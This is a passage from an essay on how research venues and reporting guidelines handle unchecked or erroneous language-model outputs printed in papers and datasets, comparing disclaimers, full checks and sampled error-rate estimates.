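The preprint server arXiv has the harshest penalty. FlowingData (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, as saying that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Research Information lists hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes to a summary, as examples of such evidence. A study of chatbots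 might legitimately print both, and might accurately caption them "unchecked output", which is what the rule punishes. However, the rule is presumably aimed at text that authors pass off as their own work. A clear border around the output and a caption that names the model should prevent most confusion.

Two guidelines for medical research recommend more detailed reporting. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items for studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) covers studies that test chatbots on health questions. The CHART Collaborative reviewed 137 such studies and found that few reported the raw prompts and outputs.

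ACL Rolling Review organises peer review for ACL's computational linguistics conferences. In its own checklist, it asks authors how they looked for data that names individual people and how they protected those people. It can reject a paper over misleading answers.

| Rules | What authors should provide | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Correct content and real references | Whether a quoted error counts as incorrect content |
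| ACL policy (Cahill and colleagues) | The location of generated background text, and evidence that they checked it for accuracy | How to label outputs that serve as examples or data |
| TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues) | Model version, prompts, settings, original and processed output, types of error, and assessors' qualifications, depending on the study | Which of the printed outputs contain the errors |
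| CHART (the CHART Collaborative) | Every response, the date and place of each query, the reference standard, and the nature of any deviation from it | Whether the correction appears beside the response |
| *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* | Version, settings, date and prompts, and where possible full logs with any changes highlighted | Whether the responses in those logs are true |

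None of these rules explicitly requires a mark on each false output. CHART comes closest, because it calls for both the responses and the ways in which they are wrong. But a study could comply by printing 200 responses in a supplement and reporting that 14 gave a wrong dose, without identifying which 14.

The ACL policy covers appendices and datasets as well as the paper. It requires evidence of checking for generated text about existing ideas, such as a background section, where the authors adopt the model's words as their own. A biography in an appendix of test outputs is different, because the paper may include it to show its errors. Requiring every such output to be correct would make no sense, but authors could reasonably be required to say whether they checked it.

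### A disclaimer, a full check or a sample

A general disclaimer takes one sentence and covers every output, but it reads the same whether 1% or 60% of the outputs are wrong. Permanent notices did not work in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, whereas highlights helped in the study by Kamei and colleagues. Neither experiment tested captions in papers, so the evidence for marking each output is indirect.

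A disclaimer that excuses every error in advance may also tempt authors to leave more of their responsibility to models. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post about the NeurIPS citations, argues that tolerating some invented evidence has this effect.

Checking every output is practical for a few examples but not for a large dataset. At five minutes each, 12 short answers in the main text take an hour to check, while 10,000 answers take months. Stating whether outputs were checked takes almost no time. A program can write "unchecked" in 10,000 rows in a second, and one specific sentence, such as "We did not check any of the outputs in Appendix C", can cover an appendix. This label is especially important when authors mark errors they happened to notice, because readers may otherwise assume that the unmarked outputs passed a check.

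Checking a random sample of the answers gives an estimate of the error rate. Suppose the authors check 400 of the 10,000 answers, which takes about 33 hours, and find 20 wrong. The estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 7%. Roughly 480 of the other 9,600 answers are probably wrong, but the sample doesn't identify which ones, so all 9,600 rows must still say "unchecked". Even if 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 100 answers in 10,000.

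Some outputs are too risky to check only by sampling, so authors could check every answer that gives a drug dose or accuses a named person, then sample the rest. They could also use a detector to find more errors to fix, provided they leave the answers found this way out of the error-rate estimate, because including them would make the dataset look worse than it is.

Cahill and colleagues also expect authors to deal with real errors that others find after publication. This is easier if a dataset has a column for the status of each answer. When a user reports that Noether's birth year is wrong, the authors can change that row from "unchecked" to "checked, wrong", add the source and the date, and leave the model's answer of "1884" unchanged.
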